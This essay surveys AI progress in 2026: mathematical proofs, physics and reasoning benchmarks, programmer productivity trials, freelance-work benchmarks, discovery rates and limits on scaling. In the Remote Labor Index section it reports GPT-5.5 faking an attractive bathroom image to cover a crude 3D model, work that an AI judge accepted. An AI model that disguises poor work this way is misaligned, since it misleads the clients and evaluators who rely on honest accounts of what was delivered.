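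The largest of these training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold McCandlish mentioned. There is good reason to expect a different balance in large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected text, while a large one can learn from a far bigger and messier collection. Strict filtering may even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that developers have to repeat the same pages dozens of times in training. This problem is especially likely with leading models, since developers train them on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla recipe recommends.

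The experiment may also understate the value of work on the models themselves. Patel and Han point out that much of this work has made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into the available memory, which brings no benefit at scales where training would have worked anyway. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) adds that many new algorithms help little with small models, or even make them worse, and become more valuable as compute grows. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token, saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

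Patel and Han's result is therefore good evidence that better text mattered a great deal for small models, but it cannot show how much of the 2026 fall in OpenAI's loss came from data. Measuring that would require the same kind of experiment at a much larger scale, with the companies' own text and training methods.

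## Autumn 2026: results beyond human experts and the failures that remain

Pachocki linked OpenAI's lowest losses to advanced mathematics. In 2026, models surpassed human experts most clearly in that field, but the same models still miscounted coffee mugs in a photograph.

### Open problems in mathematics

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the number of pairs to grow barely faster than the number of points. The disproof applied advanced number theory to an elementary question in geometry. In OpenAI's announcement, the number theorist Arul Shankar said that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas".

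In September OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning they sometimes predict an infinite speed. OpenAI checked the proof with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. How much people contributed is less clear. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and his colleague Levent Alpöge were using on a related one, and that OpenAI denied this.

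The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes below any number x. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and the formula gives about 1,700 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. Riemann stated it using the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the inputs where the function equals zero lie on a single straight line.

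In August a research version of Claude proved that a larger share of these zeros lie on the line than mathematicians had shown. Staff at Anthropic had asked it to attempt the whole hypothesis, and Anthropic called the result an "unintended byproduct" of that request. The staff contributed little mathematics. TechSpot reported that they mostly encouraged the model, for instance by telling it to "keep going". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have supplied one.

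The proof of the full hypothesis, which Alpöge released on 20 November, involved much more human direction. Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had been preparing for this problem since his student days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians already knew how to prove a similar statement for function fields, a different kind of number system. One proof, by Stepanov, relies on zeros that count several times over, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Work on a simpler case led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of constructions called theta lifts instead, and Claude proposed the chain's length. Alpöge wrote that he had guided them to the right setting, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

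An expert working with a model did what no expert had managed in 167 years. Nobody knows how far Claude would have got with a less knowledgeable partner. The August result is smaller, but it is better evidence of what a model can do with almost no mathematical help.

There is no serious doubt that the proof is correct. It is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the theorem exactly matches the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already written into Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Several independently written checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false one. Within five days, other researchers at Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines.

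Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three companies' models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements but does not prove any of them outright. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but cannot yet follow the whole argument. OpenAI had the same difficulty in October with a group of results that included the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

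Forecasters had expected much slower progress. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof was in the 2040s as late as July and still 2035 a week before the announcement.

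### Physics calculations and exam questions

Companies choose which results to announce, so a few famous proofs do not show how often models succeed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a fixed set of problems. Specialists contributed 50 unpublished calculations from across theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that was hard to guess. The researchers kept problems that models could already solve, because they wanted a representative set rather than one chosen to make models fail.

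One problem concerns the evaporation of a black hole-like object in a four-dimensional universe. A published paper had already worked out a five-dimensional version. One of its authors needed about a day to adapt his calculation, and the researchers estimate that before modern AI, other specialists would have needed several days. Two of the weaker models found the right formulas but used them without adapting them from five dimensions to four.

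Each model worked alone, with a harness that let it write and run programs. The researchers ran the test once with web search and once without.

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

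With web search, Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. The only problem it failed, which no model solved, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve and involved some wordplay. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but each time the specialists found an error in their own solution and Astra's answer was right.

No humans took the test, so the comparison with experts relies on estimates of how long the problems would take. Each model was run only once per setting, so the three-problem gap between Astra and Opus could be due to chance. But the specialists came from many fields, and Chandra and colleagues do not believe that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems. The best models are therefore well ahead of any individual, at least in breadth.

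Many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers, and a person could not have understood the notation in one of them without looking it up. Chandra and colleagues conclude from the models' results without web search that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. This does not matter to a physicist who needs a calculation done, but a score that rests on so much prior knowledge is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

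Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, is also largely a test of knowledge. In the original paper from January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That model had access to tools, which can include web search and running code, so better software around the model accounts for some of the rise.

The exam may also be closer to saturation than 74.2% suggests. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. If the whole exam had errors at that rate, a faultless model would score about 84%. All 99 were text-only questions that required several steps of reasoning, so other parts of the exam may have fewer errors.

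### ARC-AGI, a test meant to resist memory

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that memorised knowledge would help as little as possible. In the first version, from 2019, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Two people who took the private test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organisation that runs the tests, which Chollet co-founded. Language models did badly for years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more compute.

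ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. At least two members of the public had solved each one, though a typical person might not be able to solve them all. o3 scored about 3%. By December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% in ARC Prize's testing, at $2.20 per puzzle. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it uses. The leading models scored under 1% at launch, but their scores rose very quickly.

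| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, the model loses its reasoning after each action, except for the notes it writes, according to The Decoder. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and summarises older material when the record gets too long. OpenAI argued for the adapted setup in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly.

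OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of the era of AGI and relied heavily on the 99.9% score. The Next Web objected in an article titled *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. But the adapted setup only gives the model a better memory, with no hints about the games. The people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning from move to move, so the adapted setup seems fairer for comparing the model with people. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models because it gives them all the same interface.

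Memory also mattered much more than extra reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores at six levels of reasoning effort. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and were never below 96.7% in the adapted setup.

But even on the standard setup alone, the best score rose from under 1% to more than 60% in about six months, so differences in setup cannot explain the improvement. This rise is the most direct evidence against the claim that newer models are better at tasks but no better at learning unfamiliar things.

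Astra, with the adapted setup, also needed fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels compared, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the human figure for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. Leading models that worked out the rules of a game usually then played it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people even when they eventually won.

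Two doubts remain. Outsiders do not know how much Astra practiced on similar games during training, and the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize stresses the second point in its assessment, which Chollet reviewed before publication. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what models can do and accepts that it matched people's efficiency on this test, but says, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It now wants to find out how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself.

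ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and each new version of the test has measured something the last one left out, though critics can fairly complain that the test's makers keep changing the goal.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

In November, researchers at Google released a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy and that at least one recent model had got wrong (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question shows a photograph and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that use the same logic.

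The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. On average, the five models did this for 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

A drop like this is partly arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that because they made their errors repeatedly on the same questions. They seldom fail a whole family. Usually a model solves three of the questions every time but not the fourth, so it has the necessary skill but does not apply it reliably.

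The exam does not show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people tried each original question, and individuals were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the top models. Even that figure overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody tested the same person repeatedly. If human errors were random, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right about one time in five.

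People did best on questions about pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the order was reversed for the models. Visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Another AI model classified the errors, but a second one found nearly the same share.

More reasoning does little to fix visual errors. When Kelly and colleagues cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of mathematical and rule-following families it solved every time fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. For vision, the share fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A model that has misread a picture mostly works from the same misreading when it reasons for longer.

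Comparing successive versions of two leading models suggests that vision is not where models are stuck. The table gives the share of families that each model solved on all 16 tries.

| Model | Mathematics and rules | Reasoning and language | Spatial | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 81.5% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
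| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

Within about three months, vision scores rose by 16 points for OpenAI's model and 32 for Anthropic's. Scores in the reasoning and language category hardly changed, but it has only 18 families, so each one is worth more than five points and the lack of progress could easily be chance.

Some of the remaining text errors do look like memorised answers, an old complaint about language models. In 8% of wrong answers, the model either answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the researchers had changed. Three of the four human testers made a similar mistake, naming a real treaty when a question asked about an event that never happened.

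Models also differ in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model either got wrong or declined. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

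Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. If the first answers 59% of the other 40 incorrectly instead of declining, it gives about 24 wrong answers. At 4%, the second gives only one or two. An exam that counted only correct answers would rank them equal, but the second would be far safer to rely on. Since models of the same generation differ so much, frequent guessing looks more like a result of how a company trains its model than a limit of the technology. A company can therefore also release a more capable model that guesses no less often when it doesn't know the answer.

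### New ideas and checkable answers

The results of 2026 needed very different amounts of originality. The physics calculations needed little, because Chandra and colleagues chose what they call "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend known methods. Claude also didn't need a new theorem to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer could check. It finished in 11 days, "working largely autonomously", according to Anthropic. But leading mathematicians credited the models with new ideas in the work on Erdős's conjecture and in the August work on the zeta function.

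Tao had said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mathematicians have not yet studied the argument enough to say how much of either it contains, or how much came from Claude rather than Alpöge.

These successes make it hard to maintain that models only recombine what they have read. But they all came in fields where a computer can check the answer, which are also the fields where reinforcement learning works best. Williams suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, who regards the proof as a warning of dangerous AI, expects its methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Both views allow for rapid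 progress wherever success is easy to check, and they differ mostly on how many tasks fit that description. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the range is fairly broad, since the games were new to the models, although the games also register every win automatically.

Theoretical physics shows which parts of research may still be beyond language models. Chandra and colleagues observed that agents had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in the field, although their calculations were nearly perfect. OpenAI's October results include work on quantum field theory, but it examines whether existing theories are mathematically sound and doesn't propose new ones. Before a physicist has anything to calculate, someone has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a definite problem. If the problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just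 as interesting.

In the researchers' experience, current agents were poor at changing direction in this way. When asked to suggest new problems, they focused on details that a person would find dull. Chandra and colleagues could not quantify this and acknowledged that other physicists might have had different experiences. Without a measure of research taste, nobody can tell whether agents have stopped improving at it or are improving as fast as they are in their other abilities.

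## 2025 and 2026: what use at work and in research shows

In 2025 Gary Marcus doubted that companies were finding new models much more useful than old ones, even though the new models scored higher on tests. The most reliable way to check is an experiment that allows or forbids AI use at random. Surveys and company figures are easier to collect, but people can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them, as METR found in such an experiment.

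### METR's trial with experienced programmers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

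Each programmer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each job was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

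Listing the jobs in advance mattered because earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those counts without getting more work done. In METR's trial, programmers who could use AI wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a job to take, but they took longer to finish the jobs.

Allowing programmers to use AI made their jobs take 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

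Becker and colleagues watched screen recordings to see how programmers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on jobs they knew well. Programmers also said that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

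METR also had an AI agent do a small set of the same jobs alone. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A benchmark that relied on those tests would have counted many of these attempts as successes, even though the projects could not have used the code without changes.

The trial covered only 16 people, all experts on large, mature projects with strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it and thought AI could still greatly speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. A single trial also can't show whether models are becoming more useful, so METR had to repeat it with newer ones.

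### When programmers would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Programmers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
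| Second trial, new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Within a year, the returning programmers' slowdown had apparently become a speedup of similar size. But both of the newer intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because more programmers were now refusing to work without AI. Some would not join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back jobs they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the jobs where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

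An invented example shows how much this can matter. A programmer has ten jobs that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to 12 minutes and makes no difference to the other seven, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27%. If the programmer keeps those three jobs out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this. AI gave a speedup of 6% across all jobs, but 12% on jobs where the programmers had expected it to save a lot of time, which are the kinds of jobs they were holding back.

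The refusals are some evidence that AI had become more useful, since people were giving up paid work to avoid working without it. The evidence is not strong, because the programmers in the first trial also liked a tool that slowed them down, and some said it made the work take less effort. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or without AI, but that would probably make even more people refuse.

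### Tests built from paid work

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a model's work with work that professionals have already done. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with *GDPval*, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and property management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote for a client. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

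Other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with the human's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. The best of the first models tested, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a top score of 74% for February 2026. By April, OpenAI had reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

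These scores count ties as successes, so a model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50%. It would score about 60% if it tied as often as one version of GPT-5.2, which won 50% of its comparisons, tied 21% and lost 29%. The highest possible score is unclear, because human graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

*Remote Labor Index*, by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, reported very different results a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had completed for paying clients. They include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing up floor plans. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.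 In *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Scale Labs lists the most common reasons for failure as amateurish quality and incomplete work, such as videos that stopped too early.

By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is about 38 projects, up from 6. Some of the rise came from a better setup. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% with the same setup but a smaller budget, so much of Fable 5's lead probably comes from the model itself.

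GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, while the index is weighted towards images, video and 3D models, which language models handle much worse. Neither figure measures the share of all office or remote work that AI can do. For example, programming is one of the models' strengths, but the index leaves out back-end programming because evaluators cannot easily judge it in a web browser.

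The index also gives reason to doubt the assumption behind METR's time horizon that tasks that take people longer are always harder for AI. Models succeeded about as often on projects that had taken freelancers a long time as on short ones. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

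A model's score also leaves out the time spent checking its work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) estimated that models were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts on GDPval tasks, but acknowledged that this left out supervising the models and fitting their results into a real workplace. If an expert reviews a model's draft of a seven-hour task, recognises every bad draft and redoes those tasks entirely by hand, the average time per task is the review time plus the failure rate times seven hours.

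| Share of good drafts | With a 1-hour review | With a 3-hour review |
|---|---|---|
| 47.6% | 4.7 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 84.9% | 2.1 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 100% | 1 hour | 3 hours |

If the review takes an hour, the rise from 47.6% to 84.9% cuts the expert's time by more than half. But even a perfect model would make the expert only seven times faster, or a little more than twice as fast if the review takes three hours. To save more time, the expert has to check less, which is safe only if the model is very reliable. An hour is a reasonable assumption, because GDPval's graders needed more than an hour for each comparison.

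AI cannot yet replace people in checking the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and set its threshold so that it accepted about as much of the earlier models' work as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. Catching this required inspecting the 3D file.

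Both tests also leave out much of what people do at work. Brand and Burnham point out that each task comes with complete instructions and ends with a single submission. An employee often has to find out what a client wants, take account of company policy and revise the result after criticism. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions left out some context. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with near-perfect scores would change jobs more than replace them, and that people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking.

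Within these limits, the gains appear to extend beyond mathematics and programming. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's results on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks, collecting over 60,000 evaluations. The researchers found broad, continuous improvement and little sign of sudden jumps on small groups of tasks. All the tasks were ones a language model could reasonably attempt, so the study cannot show how well AI does the rest of those jobs.

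### Code written and hours saved

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

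These figures are good evidence that Claude can write code that a leading software company is willing to use, but they are weak evidence about productivity. If writing code once took 40% of an engineer's week and now takes no time, the same work takes 60% as long, so the engineer is about 1.7 times as productive, however much code Claude writes. The gain could be larger if engineers use the extra code for valuable projects they otherwise wouldn't have time for.

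More code also means more to review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the software company Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. More bugs per developer are unsurprising if each developer produces more code, but the rise in incidents per change is more worrying because it suggests that the average change had become less safe.

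People report larger gains in surveys than METR measured in its trials. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median estimates in its survey were that AI tools had made respondents three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The second figure is lower partly because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

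*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week. That estimate could be far off, since METR's programmers believed they were saving time when they were losing it.

In the survey, about 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. If a biologist can think of ten promising experiments in a morning but the laboratory can run only one a month, a model that suggests twenty will not speed up the research much, unless its best suggestion is better than the biologist's. Programmers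 have the same problem when they produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

### Have discoveries sped up?

Counting finished discoveries avoids relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared the number of discoveries made public in 2026 with the numbers from earlier years. Most of the figures count results whether or not AI contributed, so they would include discoveries by people who used AI without mentioning it.

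The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. METR counted those disclosed in several widely used programs.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026, up to the date shown | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
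| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

Better models are only one possible reason for the rise. People may also be spending much more on looking for flaws, and Anthropic alone had promised up to $100 million worth of model use for finding and fixing them. Serious flaws generally rose less than minor ones. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all known flaws. Attackers often take months to exploit a flaw, so this gap may close.

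METR thought that progress in mathematics had probably sped up too, but found the change hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. AI had also helped solve three problems, or parts of them, from well-known lists of open questions. METR called this weak evidence because solutions to such problems are rare anyway. Its count ended before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was on several of those lists.

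METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of how efficiently software does a fixed job. The chess program Stockfish, for instance, was still gaining about 50 rating points a year. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress. METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported that AI was very good at such problems. One possible explanation is that AI companies keep their own efficiency improvements secret.

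One of the seven measures has changed greatly since METR's count in August, which shows how quickly a flat record of discoveries can go out of date. Multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^ω steps, and mathematicians have tried for decades to lower the exponent ω. From 2010 to 2024, six improvements lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the AI-generated proof, released in November, that the exponent is exactly 2.25. That is a fall of 0.12, about fifty times the total fall from 2010 to 2024. The exponent describes what happens as the tables become ever larger, so the result may not make ordinary computers any faster.

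### The wider economy

Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by November 2026. This direct effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain is about 0.6%. But building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a use for its models. Productivity is a better measure of whether AI helps people work, and Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

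This falls far short of the transformation that the boldest forecasters predicted, and Marcus and Newport were right to stress the gap. Sutskever suspected that the gap arose because companies trained their models with popular tests in mind. But productivity could rise slowly even if the models' abilities were broad and still improving.

Using AI is much easier than reorganising a business around it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI had reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. That figure includes anyone who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email, even though their employer may not have changed how the business operates. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to change their procedures and governments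 their rules.

GDP also misses some of the benefit because it mostly counts what people pay, so it hardly includes help from a free chatbot. The same Stanford report estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was giving Americans $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value they got beyond what they paid.

A substantial benefit at work can be hard to see in national figures. If AI saves a quarter of the time on tasks that make up a tenth of all paid work, productivity rises by about 2.5%. If firms take five years to adopt it, that is half a percentage point a year, which ordinary ups and downs in the economy could easily hide. A better model that saved half the time on the same tasks would eventually double the effect, but economists might not notice for several years.

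Weak productivity growth in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that models have stopped improving. It may largely reflect how firms were using the models of 2024 and 2025, and how quickly people could check and apply the results. Strong productivity growth would not show that models were still improving either, because firms could keep finding uses for existing models for years.

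## Late 2026: what could stop improvement, and what would follow if it stopped

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the panel of 12 concluded that scaling had driven the main advances since 2021 but was running short of new, high-quality data, and that compute for the leading models had become too expensive.

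The panel expected developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, and did not predict that models would stop improving. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's 12 main points, the last of which is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Twelve days later, OpenAI published the record in which Cotra and Denain found pretraining loss falling about seven times as fast as before. Both findings could be right, since a company can progress rapidly while using up something it cannot easily replace.

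### Chips and power

Epoch AI published the best-known forecast of physical limits, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, in August 2024. It estimated how large a training run could be in 2030, considering each possible bottleneck separately.

| Bottleneck | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it would allow, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
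| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100s or their equivalent | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing data between and within chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chips as the tightest limits. That is roughly 10,000 times as many operations as outsiders estimate for GPT-4, and would continue the trend of training compute growing fourfold each year.

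Power for a five-gigawatt site would be hard to find, but the amount is plausible. *斯坦福《2026人工智能指数报告》* (毛, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about six times what the site would need. Local opposition could be as much of an obstacle as engineering. According to Constantin, American voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

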